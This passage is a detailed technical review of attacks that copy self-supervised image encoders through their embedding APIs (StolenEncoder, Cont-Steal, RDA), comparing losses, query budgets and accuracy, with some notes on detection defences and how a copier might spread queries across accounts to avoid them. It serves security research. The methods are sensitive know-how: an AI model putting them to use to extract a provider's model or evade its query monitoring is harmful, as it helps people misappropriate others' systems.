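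Two other results suggest that unfamiliar pictures are not a serious problem. Ericsson and Gouk repeated their measurements on cluttered everyday scenes from COCO and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and found the same pattern of similarities as on ImageNet. But their encoder had learned from a large and varied collection, and a victim trained on ten classes of small pictures might generalise less well. Liu and colleagues tested such a victim, giving the copier pictures from different sources. The surrogate reached 78.8% on traffic signs with either the victim's own CIFAR10 training pictures or CIFAR10 pictures the victim had not been trained on, and 79.4% with ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet figure should have been the lowest if reuse depended on familiar pictures.

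### Masked-image victims

The premise is weaker for masked-image encoders such as MAE, because predicting hidden pixels requires information about colour and position. Converting an image to greyscale changes the pixels to be predicted, and flipping it moves them. *MAST* (2023), which presents a training method built on augmentations, puts MAE in a separate category and notes that MAE succeeds without explicitly learning invariance to such changes.

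Some theoretical work finds a weaker kind of alignment in MAE. *How Mask Matters* (2022) argues that a low reconstruction error forces the encoder to align the visible part of a picture with the hidden part, if some encoder paired with the same decoder could reconstruct pictures well. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) places the alignment in individual patches, because the output for a given position has to match the same piece of the picture whichever patches are hidden. Both arguments concern invariance to hiding parts of a picture, and neither gives a reason to expect invariance to flips or colour changes.

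In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) hid random patches of a picture in 100 different ways and found that MAE's embeddings kept nearly the same direction. In one example, the embeddings' lengths stayed between 92.4 and 95.4. For a version of MAE fine-tuned to classify ImageNet pictures, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered and unaltered pictures was 0.97 under the mildest blur, 0.79 under the strongest, and 0.85 when they hid the half of the patches that received the most attention.

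These scores may be higher than they would be for an encoder with only masked-image training, because fine-tuning on labels tends to make a network less sensitive to blur. Shrivastava and colleagues also used the raw embeddings, without the centring that Ericsson and Gouk applied. Raw embeddings of unrelated pictures can be similar if they share a large common component, so 0.85 is hard to judge without a figure for unrelated pictures. The tests did not include crops, flips or colour changes, which a copier would normally use.

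The copier can use 150 extra queries, a tenth of a 1,500-query budget, to check whether a particular victim satisfies the premise. It sends one flipped, one recoloured and one greyscale version of each of 50 pictures, then compares the replies with the stored embeddings of the originals and with those of other pictures. If one alteration moves the embeddings a long way, the copier can leave it out of training.

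### Why fresh queries brought no gain

Fresh queries did not improve accuracy in the ablation, although in principle they give the copier more information, since each one reveals the victim's actual output for a new input. Reuse scored one point higher with 1,500 pictures and 0.06 points higher with 2,500. Liu and colleagues report both 79.17% and 79.43% for their default settings, so small differences mean little, but any advantage from 150,000 additional queries should have been visible.

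The simplest explanation is that the two targets were nearly the same. The victim was a SimCLR encoder trained with flips, colour shifts and greyscale, and the copier used exactly those alterations. Under these conditions, the victim's embedding of a view gives the copier little information beyond what is already in the stored embedding.

Views may instead help mainly by teaching the surrogate invariance, while extracting little further information from the victim. Under reuse, the loss is lowest when all views of a picture get the same embedding, which is also the aim of contrastive training. The stored embeddings keep different pictures apart, as negatives do in SimCLR. Local pretraining reached 66% with this kind of training alone. The crops-only run is also consistent with this explanation. Crops probably violate the premise of reuse more than any other alteration in the test, and the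 surrogate still reached 74.8%, although larger training steps may explain part of that.

A network can learn some useful features by predicting the embeddings of an untrained network. In an experiment from the development of BYOL, described in *ConCL* (2022), researchers froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its embeddings from altered pictures. A linear probe classified 1.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly using the random network's embeddings and 18.8% using the trained network's. The random weights held no information about the categories, so the improvement must have come from the pictures, the alterations and the training procedure. The same control would be informative for StolenEncoder. If a surrogate trained on a random network's embeddings also did well on traffic signs, less of the StolenEncoder surrogate's accuracy could be attributed to the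 victim.

Distillation research gives a reason not to generalise from this result. *Knowledge distillation* (2021), by Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 student from a large ImageNet classifier. In one, the student learned from a single precomputed teacher output per picture. In the other, the teacher processed the same crop as the student. After 90 epochs, accuracy was 76.5% with fixed targets and 78.1% with matching crops. After 9,600 epochs, it was 77.0% and 81.8%. The fixed-target student had peaked at 78.1% after 1,200 epochs and then started to overfit, while the other continued to improve.

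Navaneet and colleagues, who distil embeddings rather than class probabilities, also report better students when teacher and student receive the same mildly altered image. They stored the teacher's outputs in advance for some runs, but did so to save time.

Both findings can be right because the conditions differ. Beyer and colleagues used over a million pictures and relied on crops, which can remove the object a fixed answer refers to. StolenEncoder's default views leave the object in place, and its standard run with 2,500 pictures has only about 3,900 training steps. In a run that short, the surrogate may still be learning the broad layout of the victim's embeddings, and an approximate target is good enough for that. With many more pictures and a longer run, fresh queries might give better results than reuse. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with fresh queries at 200 epochs.

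Reuse also introduces an error that downstream accuracy may not show. A surrogate that learns its targets perfectly gives every altered view of a picture the same embedding, so it is more invariant than its victim. Its embedding of an altered picture is wrong by exactly the distance the victim's embedding moves. This makes the copy less faithful, and it can also make it less useful. Ericsson and Gouk used their encoders to locate landmarks on faces, such as the corners of the eyes. The encoder trained with the full set of alterations explained 47% of the variation in the landmarks' positions, while one trained without crops and flips explained 68%. Even the traffic-sign task contains mirror-image pairs, such as "turn left ahead" and "turn right ahead", which an encoder completely invariant to flips could not tell apart.

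## Contrastive objectives: using other images as reference points

Regression scores each picture separately, whether or not the copier trains on altered views. The loss depends on how far an embedding is from its target, but not on its position relative to the embeddings of other pictures. Suppose the victim's embeddings of a cat and a dog point 40° and 50° away from some axis. One surrogate returns 45° and 55°, and another returns 45° for both. Every embedding is off by 5°, so the two surrogates have the same cosine loss. A classifier can still separate the animals using the first surrogate's embeddings, which keep the 10° gap, but not using the second's, which are identical.

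A surrogate with no regression error would also reproduce the distances between embeddings. In practice there are always errors, especially on new images, and a contrastive objective penalises those that give different images similar embeddings. Sha and colleagues built their method, Cont-Steal, on this idea. They describe the embeddings of other images as "anchors" that help to locate each image's embedding.

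### The Cont-Steal objective

Cont-Steal adapts SimCLR's loss to train a surrogate encoder against a fixed victim encoder. For each batch of N images, the copier makes two views of every image with RandAugment, a standard tool that applies a series of randomly chosen alterations. The copier sends one view to the victim as a query and passes the other through the surrogate, which gives N embeddings from each encoder.

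For each surrogate embedding, the match is the victim's embedding of the other view of the same picture. The negatives are the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings of the other N − 1 pictures, so a batch of 128 gives one match and 254 negatives. The training program adjusts the surrogate's weights to raise the cosine similarity to the match and lower the similarity to the negatives. In the next epoch, it makes new views and sends new queries.

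Write Vᵢ for the victim's embedding of its view of picture i, Sᵢ for the surrogate's embedding of the other view, and τ for the temperature. The loss for picture i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(Sᵢ, Vᵢ)/τ) / (E + W) ]

E = Σₖ exp(cos(Sᵢ, Vₖ)/τ), summed over all N pictures

W = Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(Sᵢ, Sₖ)/τ), summed over the other N − 1 pictures

E compares the surrogate embedding with the victim's embeddings, including the matching one, and W compares it with the surrogate's other embeddings. The program averages ℓᵢ over the batch. Without W, the formula is InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, applied across the two encoders.

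Suppose a batch has three pictures and the temperature is 0.5. One picture's surrogate embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to its match, 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two victim embeddings, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two surrogate embeddings. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 4.95 for the match, 1.49 and 1.22 for the victim negatives, and 1.82 and 1.22 for the surrogate negatives. These add up to 10.71, so the match's share is 4.95/10.71, or 46%, and the loss is −log(4.95/10.71), about 0.77. Without the surrogate negatives, the share would be 65% and the loss 0.44.

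The push on each negative is proportional to its share of the total, so the surrogate embedding with similarity 0.3 is pushed about 1.5 times as hard as the one at 0.1. A lower temperature exaggerates these differences. At 0.07, the value Wu and colleagues use for a similar loss, the match accounts for 99.9% of the total and the loss is only 0.001. The picture would contribute almost nothing to training, even though its similarity to the match is still only 0.8.

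### Why the best score is not an exact copy

In the worked example, raising the match from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the loss from 0.77 to 0.67. Keeping the match at 0.8 but lowering both within-surrogate similarities to zero would cut it by the same amount. The surrogate can therefore lower its loss without getting any closer to the victim.

The contrastive loss can even fall when the surrogate's embeddings move away from the victim's. Suppose the victim's embeddings of two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they are about 26° apart, and all views of a picture have the same embedding. If the surrogate copies the victim exactly, each picture has a match of 1 and two negatives at 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.97 at a temperature of 0.5. If the surrogate instead turns each embedding 20° outwards, the match falls to 0.94, but the similarity to the other picture falls to 0.70 for the victim's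 embedding and 0.41 for the surrogate's, and the loss drops to 0.67. In a large batch, the negatives push each embedding in many directions and partly cancel out, but pictures with similar victim embeddings will still tend to end up too far apart in the surrogate. Regression doesn't have this bias, because its loss is zero for an exact copy.

Measurements by Dziedzic and colleagues are consistent with this. They copied a CIFAR10 encoder with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries and measured the average Euclidean distance between the victim's embeddings and the copy's. The distance was 14.6 for a copy trained with squared error and 40 for one trained with InfoNCE. It was 34.1 for an unrelated encoder, trained like the victim but from a different random start. Cosine similarity ignores length, so some of the InfoNCE copy's distance may come from errors in length rather than direction.

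Exaggerated distances between image embeddings may not harm a downstream classifier, and may even help it. But a copier who wants to search an index of the victim's embeddings has more reason to prefer regression.

### Comparison with regression and StolenEncoder

Sha and colleagues compared several objectives for copying a victim encoder trained on CIFAR10. They fitted a linear probe for CIFAR10's ten classes on the victim and another on the copy. The table shows the agreement between the two probes.

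| Objective | CIFAR10 pictures as queries | STL10 pictures as queries |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without views | 78.5% | 49.9% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| KL divergence | 21.3% | 17.8% |

Cont-Steal came first with both sets of queries. It beat regression by 6 points when the copier used the kind of images the victim was trained on, and by 33 points with STL10. The lead with STL10 held across victims trained with SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, where Cont-Steal reached 83% to 85% agreement and regression reached 45% to 50%. Sha and colleagues also report gains over regression on MAE and CLIP.

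The 33-point gap does not isolate the effect of contrast, because the regression baseline also lacks views. StolenEncoder, which uses views but no negatives, closes about four fifths of the gap. Sha and colleagues may have run InfoNCE on unaltered images, since they list the use of views among the differences between Cont-Steal and the methods of Dziedzic and colleagues. If so, negatives alone raised agreement from 49.9% to 80.6%, and either views or negatives can provide most of the benefit.

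Cont-Steal's 2.3-point lead over InfoNCE is too small to be certain. In a separate test of learning rates, Sha and colleagues report 81.3% for Cont-Steal with STL10 queries, in what appears to be the same setting as the 82.9% above. The 1.6-point difference between these two results is most of the lead.

The copy trained with KL divergence did little better than the roughly 10% agreement expected from guessing among ten classes, probably because of a problem with the implementation. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, so the program first has to convert each embedding into one. Wu and colleagues also tried KL divergence on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, and their copy classified 77.4% of CIFAR10 pictures correctly, compared with 74.0% for their InfoNCE copy.

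### Contrast against cosine regression

Cont-Steal also differs from the regression baseline in using cosine similarity instead of squared error. The ablation by Wu and colleagues separates the two changes better, because they compared all the losses using the same 2,500 pictures, kind of views and stored targets. Their closest equivalent to Cont-Steal has both kinds of negatives but leaves the match out of the denominator.

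| Loss | Average of seven tasks | CIFAR10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 61.0% | 65.7% | 63.0% | 32.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 72.5% | 80.2% | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| InfoNCE | 69.4% | 74.0% | 68.9% | 58.8% |
| Cont-Steal-style loss | 72.2% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 65.8% |

On average, pushing away the embeddings of other images did no better than plain cosine regression. It scored nearly 5 points lower on CIFAR10 and on house numbers, but 10 points higher on traffic signs.

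Wu and colleagues suggest that regression fits the copier's own pictures too closely, while the contrastive loss generalises better to tasks with different-looking images. The results on traffic signs fit that account, but those on house numbers are harder to explain. Wu and colleagues say house numbers resemble the copier's pictures, but the copier's pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, which consists mostly of animals and objects.

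A copier can also combine the two objectives. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes a weighted sum of regression and contrastive losses as common in vision research. When Wu and colleagues added their regression terms to the Cont-Steal-style loss, the average rose to 73.3%, less than a point above cosine regression alone. Accuracy on traffic signs was 62.8%, so the combination kept most of the contrastive loss's advantage there.

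### Do the within-surrogate negatives matter?

*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes the success of contrastive training to a balance of alignment, where matching pairs lie close together, and uniformity, where the embeddings as a whole spread out. In ordinary contrastive training, the negatives have to create that spread. A victim's embeddings already have whatever spread its training produced, and a surrogate that matches them has the same spread, so it is less obvious why a copier should also push the surrogate's embeddings apart.

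Sha and colleagues argue that the extra terms provide more anchors. They copied a BYOL encoder with the full loss and with part of it removed. Using the full loss instead of the reduced one raised agreement from 31.4% to 81.7% with STL10 queries, from 24.2% to 84.4% with CIFAR10 queries, and from 17.6% to 65.5% with house numbers.

According to the text, the reduced loss lacks the within-surrogate terms (W in the formula above), but according to the table's row labels, it lacks the terms that compare the two encoders (E). *Towards Comprehensive Security Assessment in Machine Learning Pipelines*, a doctoral thesis (Sha, 2024), repeats the table with the same mismatch.

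The version in the text is hard to reconcile with the group's other results. Removing W leaves InfoNCE, which reached 80.6% with STL10 queries in their comparison. The victim in that comparison was probably a SimCLR encoder rather than a BYOL one, but that difference is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 50 points. If they removed E instead, the loss would still pull each surrogate embedding towards its match and push the surrogate embeddings apart, so a near-total failure would also be surprising. A bug in the reduced version would explain the figures under either reading.

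The ablation by Wu and colleagues gives a more plausible estimate of the effect. Switching from InfoNCE to the Cont-Steal-style loss, which mainly adds the within-surrogate negatives, raised the average by 2.8 points and accuracy on traffic signs by 7 points.

Sha and colleagues found that larger batches did not improve agreement, even though they give each picture more negatives. Agreement was 82.7% with batches of 16 pictures, 81.3% with 128 and 77.5% with 256. This suggests that the number of anchors isn't what matters, but the test isn't clean, because larger batches also mean fewer weight updates per epoch and the learning rate stayed the same. Still, the 30 negatives per picture in batches of 16 were enough for a result as good as any in the test.

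The push can also do harm if the victim's embeddings are unevenly spread. When copying CLIP, whose image embeddings are less evenly spread than those of an ImageNet encoder, Wu and colleagues gave the contrastive part of their loss one twentieth the weight of the regression part.

### Six losses at 9,000 queries

With the same CIFAR10 victim and the same 9,000 queries as in their regression test, Dziedzic and colleagues tried a wider range of losses.

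| Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, for comparison | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Squared error | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| SoftNN | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| SupCon | 78.5% | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Wasserstein | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Barlow | 26.9% | 26.6% | 26.2% |

SoftNN (soft nearest neighbour) is also a contrastive loss, but it usually measures Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. SupCon is a contrastive loss that uses labels to treat all images of the same class as matches. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. The Barlow loss, from the self-supervised method Barlow Twins, trains each entry of one embedding to correlate with the same entry of the other embedding and with none of its other entries.

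Excluding SupCon, squared error and the contrastive losses scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR10 and STL10. Contrast made a clear difference only on house numbers, where InfoNCE scored 11 points higher than squared error. The copies made with InfoNCE, SoftNN and SupCon all beat the victim on that task, so the advantage there is that the copies are more useful rather than more faithful.

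SupCon's 78.5% is not comparable with the other CIFAR10 results. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that SupCon needs labelled queries, and they took the labels from the CIFAR10 test set, on which they also measured accuracy. The same problem arose when they copied an encoder trained on house numbers. SupCon reached 92.1% on house numbers, well above the victim's 80.5%, but scored lower than squared error by 9 points on CIFAR10 and 12 on STL10.

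The Barlow loss may have failed because it conflicts with the aim of copying. If two entries of the victim's embedding tend to rise and fall together, a faithful copy of either one will correlate with both, and the loss penalises its correlation with the other. Ordinary Barlow Twins training avoids this conflict because both embeddings can change, whereas here the victim's embedding is fixed.

No single contrastive loss was best in every test. Against the house-number victim, SoftNN did worse than squared error on all three tasks, while InfoNCE beat it by 4 to 6 points. Against the larger ImageNet victim, with 50,000 ImageNet pictures as queries, InfoNCE did better than squared error on all five tasks, including CIFAR10 (65.2% to 51.0%). With 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures as queries, squared error did better on CIFAR10 (75.7% to 61.8%) and CIFAR100, but worse on the other three tasks. This resembles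 the ablation by Wu and colleagues, where regression did best on pictures like those the victim was trained on and the contrastive loss did better on traffic signs. Dziedzic and colleagues also conclude that squared error tends to do better with few queries and InfoNCE with many.

### Recreating the projection head

SimCLR applies its contrastive loss to the output of its projection head, so a copier might expect a contrastive loss to work better on the output of a rebuilt head than on the embeddings the service returns.

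To rebuild the head, Dziedzic and colleagues sent two views of each picture to the victim, then used SimSiam's method to train a small network to produce matching outputs for the two returned embeddings. They put both the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings through this network before computing the loss. In another test, they assumed the copier had access to the victim's real head.

| Method | CIFAR10 | STL10 | House numbers |
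|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of embeddings | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Rebuilt head | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Access to the real head | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

The rebuilt head made the copy much worse. The other two rows differ slightly because the direct comparison used the SoftNN loss and the run with the real head used InfoNCE. With InfoNCE applied directly to the embeddings, the figures are 75.5%, 64.6% and 69.6%, almost identical to those with the real head, so even the victim's own projection head barely helps a copier.

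Dziedzic and colleagues report that rebuilding the head improved results with some losses, including InfoNCE, and worsened them with others, including squared error. But rebuilding the head takes two queries per image, and they chose direct comparison as their standard method.

### The price of fresh views

The main objection to Cont-Steal is the number of queries, since it sends a new view of every picture in every epoch. Wu and colleagues calculate that 2,500 pictures over 100 epochs take 250,000 queries, against 2,500 for regression or StolenEncoder. Their Cont-Steal run trained in about four minutes, slightly less than StolenEncoder, so computing time is not the problem.

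In their rerun of the three methods on a CIFAR10 victim, Cont-Steal's accuracy ratio averaged 88.5% over seven downstream tasks and StolenEncoder's averaged 82.1%. Most of the difference comes from traffic signs, where Cont-Steal's ratio was 95.6% and StolenEncoder's was 63.7%. On the other six tasks, the averages were 87.4% and 85.1%, so Cont-Steal gained about two points while using a hundred times as many queries. The traffic-sign gap is uncertain, because the StolenEncoder paper had reported a ratio of 98% on that task with its own set-up.

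Querying new pictures works better than querying new views of the same pictures. Wu and colleagues also ran StolenEncoder with 25,000 different pictures, and it reached 76.2% accuracy on CIFAR10. Cont-Steal's ratio for that task works out at about 73%, from 25,000 queries on 2,500 pictures. Unlabelled pictures are usually easy to find, but a copier with very few might still choose Cont-Steal.

Sha's thesis gives agreement figures for 100 combinations of dataset size and training length, with STL10 queries against a SimCLR victim trained on CIFAR10. Cont-Steal beats plain regression even with the same number of queries. It reached 56% agreement using a tenth of the pictures for 10 epochs, while regression reached 48% using every picture once. StolenEncoder is the more relevant competitor, though, and it reached 76.6% in the earlier comparison with one query per picture. With ten times as many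 queries, Cont-Steal reached 71% or 72%, depending on whether the copier used fewer pictures or fewer epochs.

The cost estimate in Sha's thesis appears to leave out the repeated queries. Sha estimates that a Cont-Steal copy costs about $12, compared with $55 to $61 for training the same encoder from scratch. Of the $12, $10 pays for 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. Over 100 epochs, that covers only 100 pictures if each is queried once per epoch.

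Repeated views also make the copier easier to notice. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defence in which the service puts each embedding through its projection head, compares the output with those from the customer's earlier queries, and returns random noise if it finds a close match. When a copier used InfoNCE and sent two views of each picture, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 53.1% to 41.2%, while an ordinary customer's classifier dropped only from 66.9% to 65.4%. At one threshold, the defence missed 21% of the repeated pictures and wrongly flagged 16% of the unrelated ones. A copier could also spread the views over several accounts to avoid detection. But Cont-Steal sends a hundred views of each picture, which gives the service many more chances to find a match.

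Contrastive losses don't have to have these drawbacks. The formula works just as well if the Vₖ are stored embeddings and only the surrogate gets new views. Dziedzic and colleagues ran InfoNCE and SoftNN without any views, querying the victim once for each of their 9,000 pictures. On their CIFAR10 victim, both losses matched or beat squared error, except that InfoNCE was 0.2 points worse on STL10.

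## Averaging several views into one target

StolenEncoder sends each picture to the victim once, while Cont-Steal sends a new view in every epoch. RDA, which Wu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in October 2024, lies between the two. Before training starts, the copier sends a fixed number of views of each picture, ten by default, and averages the victim's replies into a single target. RDA stands for "refine, discriminate and align", where refining is the averaging and the other two words refer to the two parts of the training loss.

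### Prototypes

For each picture xᵢ, the copier makes n views by cropping and altering it at random, sends them to the victim, and stores the mean of the returned embeddings:

pᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_c V(A_c(xᵢ))

where A_c(xᵢ) is the c-th view. Wu and colleagues call this mean a prototype, a term they take from methods that represent a whole class of images by its average embedding. Training then runs without the victim. In each epoch, the program makes five new views of every picture, passes them through the surrogate, and compares the outputs with the picture's prototype.

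The method makes nN queries for n views of each of N pictures, however long training lasts. With ten views of each of 2,500 pictures, it makes 25,000 queries, compared with 2,500 for StolenEncoder and 250,000 for Cont-Steal over 100 epochs.

Averaging loses less information than it might seem to. Suppose the victim returns (3, 4) and (5, 0) for two views of a picture, so the prototype is (4, 2), and the surrogate returns (4, 3). Its squared distances from the two embeddings are 2 and 10, which average 6. Its squared distance from the prototype is 1, and the other 5 is the average squared distance of the two embeddings from their own mean. In general, for a surrogate embedding s and victim embeddings v_c with mean p,

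(1/n) · Σ_c ‖s − v_c‖² = ‖s − p‖² + (1/n) · Σ_c ‖v_c − p‖²

The last term does not depend on the surrogate, so training on the prototype with squared error is equivalent to training on all n embeddings at once.

The formula also makes precise the complaint of Wu and colleagues that a single embedding is a biased target. If s is the original picture's embedding, its mean squared distance to the views' embeddings exceeds the prototype's by the squared distance between s and the prototype. But most applications embed whole pictures rather than random crops, and for a whole picture the original embedding is exactly the right target.

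Using more views makes the target steadier. If the views' embeddings scatter independently around some centre, the mean of ten typically lies about a third as far from the centre as a single embedding does, and the mean of a hundred a tenth as far. Most of the benefit should therefore come from the first few views, which fits the results Wu and colleagues report on CIFAR10. Accuracy was 76.5% with one view per prototype, 77.7% with five and 78.8% with ten. With 15 to 100 views, it varied between 77.7% and 79.2% with no upward trend.

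A prototype discards the link between each view and its embedding. The copier already has ten exact input-output pairs per picture and could instead train the surrogate to match each view's own embedding. Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison. In distillation experiments by Beyer and colleagues, a student learned more when it saw the same crop as the teacher than when it had one fixed target per picture, so matching each view separately seems worth testing.

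### The contrastive part of the loss

The "discriminate" part adapts the loss that Sha and colleagues designed for Cont-Steal, with prototypes in place of fresh victim embeddings. For a single view, the loss is

D = −log [ exp(cos(Sᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ ( exp(cos(Sᵢ, pₖ)/τ) + exp(cos(Sᵢ, Sₖ)/τ) ) ]

With five views, the program averages the numerator and the denominator over the views before taking the logarithm.

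Because the match appears only in the numerator, the pull towards it on a single view stays at 1/τ, however good the match already is. At RDA's temperature of 0.07, that is about 14.3. In Cont-Steal's formula, the pull fades as the match's share of the total approaches 100%. In the earlier example with three pictures, the constant pull is more than 900 times as strong as the pull under Cont-Steal's formula at the same temperature.

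### The aligning part and its logarithms

The other part of the loss compares each surrogate embedding with its own prototype. For each picture, let E be the mean squared distance between the surrogate's embeddings of the five views and the prototype, and let C be their mean cosine similarity to it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The aligning loss is

A = log E − log C

The program averages D and A over the pictures and adds the two averages, weighting them equally by default. Wu and colleagues describe E as a measure of amplitude, or length, and C as a measure of angle. But squared distance also depends on direction, so errors in direction count in both terms.

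Wu and colleagues use logarithms so that a given increase in error raises the loss more when the match is already good. Under plain squared error, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 adds as much to the loss as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. With logarithms, the first rise adds 0.29 and the second adds 0.12.

Taking the logarithm of the squared error greatly changes the gradient. For one embedding at distance r from its prototype, the gradient has magnitude 2r without the logarithm and 2/r with it.

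| Distance from the prototype | Pull of squared error | Pull of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |

The gradient of the squared error shrinks as the surrogate gets closer to the target, while the gradient of its logarithm grows. The loss would fall to minus infinity at an exact match, but E averages the error over five different views, so all five would have to land exactly on the prototype. Halving a picture's error lowers the loss by 0.69 whatever the starting error, so going from 0.08 to 0.04 counts as much as going from 8 to 4. The disadvantage is that the pictures the surrogate fits worst get the smallest gradients.

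For the angle term, the logarithm has the opposite effect and penalizes a given drop in C more when the match is poor. A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 0.18. Wu and colleagues justify this logarithm by applying it to the reciprocal, 1/C. It does make the penalty for poor matches flatter than the reciprocal would, but steeper than the plain similarity would.

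The supplement to *Refine, Discriminate and Align (RDA)* compares the logarithms with two alternatives, averaging three runs of each. One uses the plain squared error minus the similarity. The other uses exponentials, which penalise increases in error more heavily when the match is already bad. Average accuracy over four downstream tasks was 67.5% with logarithms, 66.3% with exponentials and 65.6% with the plain version. The exponentials should have come last if the improvement were due to a stronger pull near a good match. The three versions also produce losses of different sizes, which changes the balance with the contrastive part, and Wu and colleagues do not report adjusting the weights to compensate.

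### Results with the same 2,500 images

The main comparison uses a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 as the victim and gives every method the same 2,500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet. It includes two versions of RDA. In the version that uses fewer queries, the copier queries the victim once with each unaltered picture and does no averaging. The table gives accuracy ratios in per cent.

| Task | Regression | StolenEncoder | Cont-Steal | RDA, one query per image | RDA, ten views per image |
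|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,500 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR100 | 45.4 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| STL10 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| Traffic signs | 20.3 | 63.7 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 101.6 |
| House numbers | 68.3 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 96.2 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Clothing | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 100.8 |
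| Average | 64.0 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 |

RDA with one query per image scores slightly higher on average than Cont-Steal, which uses a hundred times as many queries. Using ten views per image raises RDA's average score by four points.

RDA's lead over StolenEncoder is less certain. Liu and colleagues had not released their code, so the comparison uses a version of StolenEncoder reimplemented from their paper, according to the code page for *Refine, Discriminate and Align (RDA)*. With one query per image, RDA leads by an average of 7.7 points, but more than half of that lead comes from traffic signs, the task on which the reimplementation fell furthest below the original results. On the other six tasks, the lead averages 3.9 points.

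RDA also needs more computation per epoch, because it passes five views of each image through the surrogate. Training took 10.7 minutes with RDA, 5.5 with StolenEncoder and 4.1 with Cont-Steal. To compensate, Wu and colleagues trained the other methods for 300 epochs instead of 100, and RDA still had the highest accuracy on CIFAR10.

They also ran a smaller test on tasks with more categories.

| Task | Regression | StolenEncoder | Cont-Steal | RDA |
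|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 34.3 | 79.8 | 92.1 | 94.8 |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 31.4 | 44.6 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| Food, 101 classes | 28.8 | 40.0 | 79.3 | 79.8 |

RDA scored highest on all three, but beat Cont-Steal by less than three points. On bird species, which often differ only in small details, even RDA reached little more than half of the victim's accuracy.

### More images or more views

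The comparison with 2,500 images varies the number of queries, but a copier who pays per query and has plenty of images needs one that fixes the number of queries and varies the number of images. Wu and colleagues therefore divided a budget of 2,500 queries in several ways and measured accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Method | Images | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 2,500 | 1 | 76.36% |
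| RDA | 1,250 | 2 | 71.44% |
| RDA | 625 | 4 | 67.07% |
| RDA | 500 | 5 | 65.38% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 1 | 71.98% |

At this scale, more images are clearly better than more views. RDA scores 11 points lower when its 2,500 queries cover five views each of 500 images than when they cover 2,500 images once each, and this puts it below StolenEncoder. With two views per image, RDA roughly matches StolenEncoder while using half as many images.

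Training on the smaller sets also took fewer steps, since 100 epochs over 500 pictures involve a fifth as many as 100 epochs over 2,500. In a separate experiment with ten views per picture, accuracy was 66.1% after 100 epochs on 500 pictures and 72.9% after the same number of steps, or 20 epochs, on 2,500. The run with 500 pictures had stopped improving after 60 epochs, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

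In the same experiment, extra views helped little when pictures were scarce. With 500 pictures, going from five views each to ten doubled the number of queries to 5,000 but raised accuracy by less than a point, to 66.1%. Querying 2,500 pictures once each gave accuracy ten points higher with half as many queries. Starting from 2,500 pictures with ten views each, doubling the number of pictures took 25,000 more queries and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.6%. Going from ten views to a hundred instead took 225,000 more queries and raised accuracy only to 79.0%.

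Wu and colleagues also compare the methods at 25,000 queries. RDA reached 78.50% with ten views of 2,500 pictures, and StolenEncoder reached 76.23% with 25,000 pictures. They point out that RDA did better with a tenth of the pictures. But RDA had already reached 76.36% with one query for each of its 2,500 pictures, so most of its advantage does not come from averaging. Using the extra 22,500 queries on new pictures raised StolenEncoder's accuracy by 4.3 points, while using them on new views raised RDA's by 2.1. The comparison leaves out RDA with 25,000 pictures queried once each, which would probably have been the best use of the queries.

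Averaging makes most sense for a copier who has queries left but no more suitable pictures. It may also help if the service adds random noise to its replies. The mean of ten replies has only about a third as much independent noise as a single reply, while an ordinary customer who sends each picture once gets the full amount. Wu and colleagues found that noise reduced the accuracy of the victim's own downstream classifier more than that of the copy, and averaging is a plausible reason. But a service can detect ten views of the same picture more easily than one.

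### How much the loss contributes

RDA with ten views beats StolenEncoder by 11.7 points on average. With one query per image it still wins by 7.7 points, so about two thirds of the gain doesn't come from averaging. That part could come from RDA's loss, its use of crops, or its training on five views of each picture per epoch, all of which differ from StolenEncoder.

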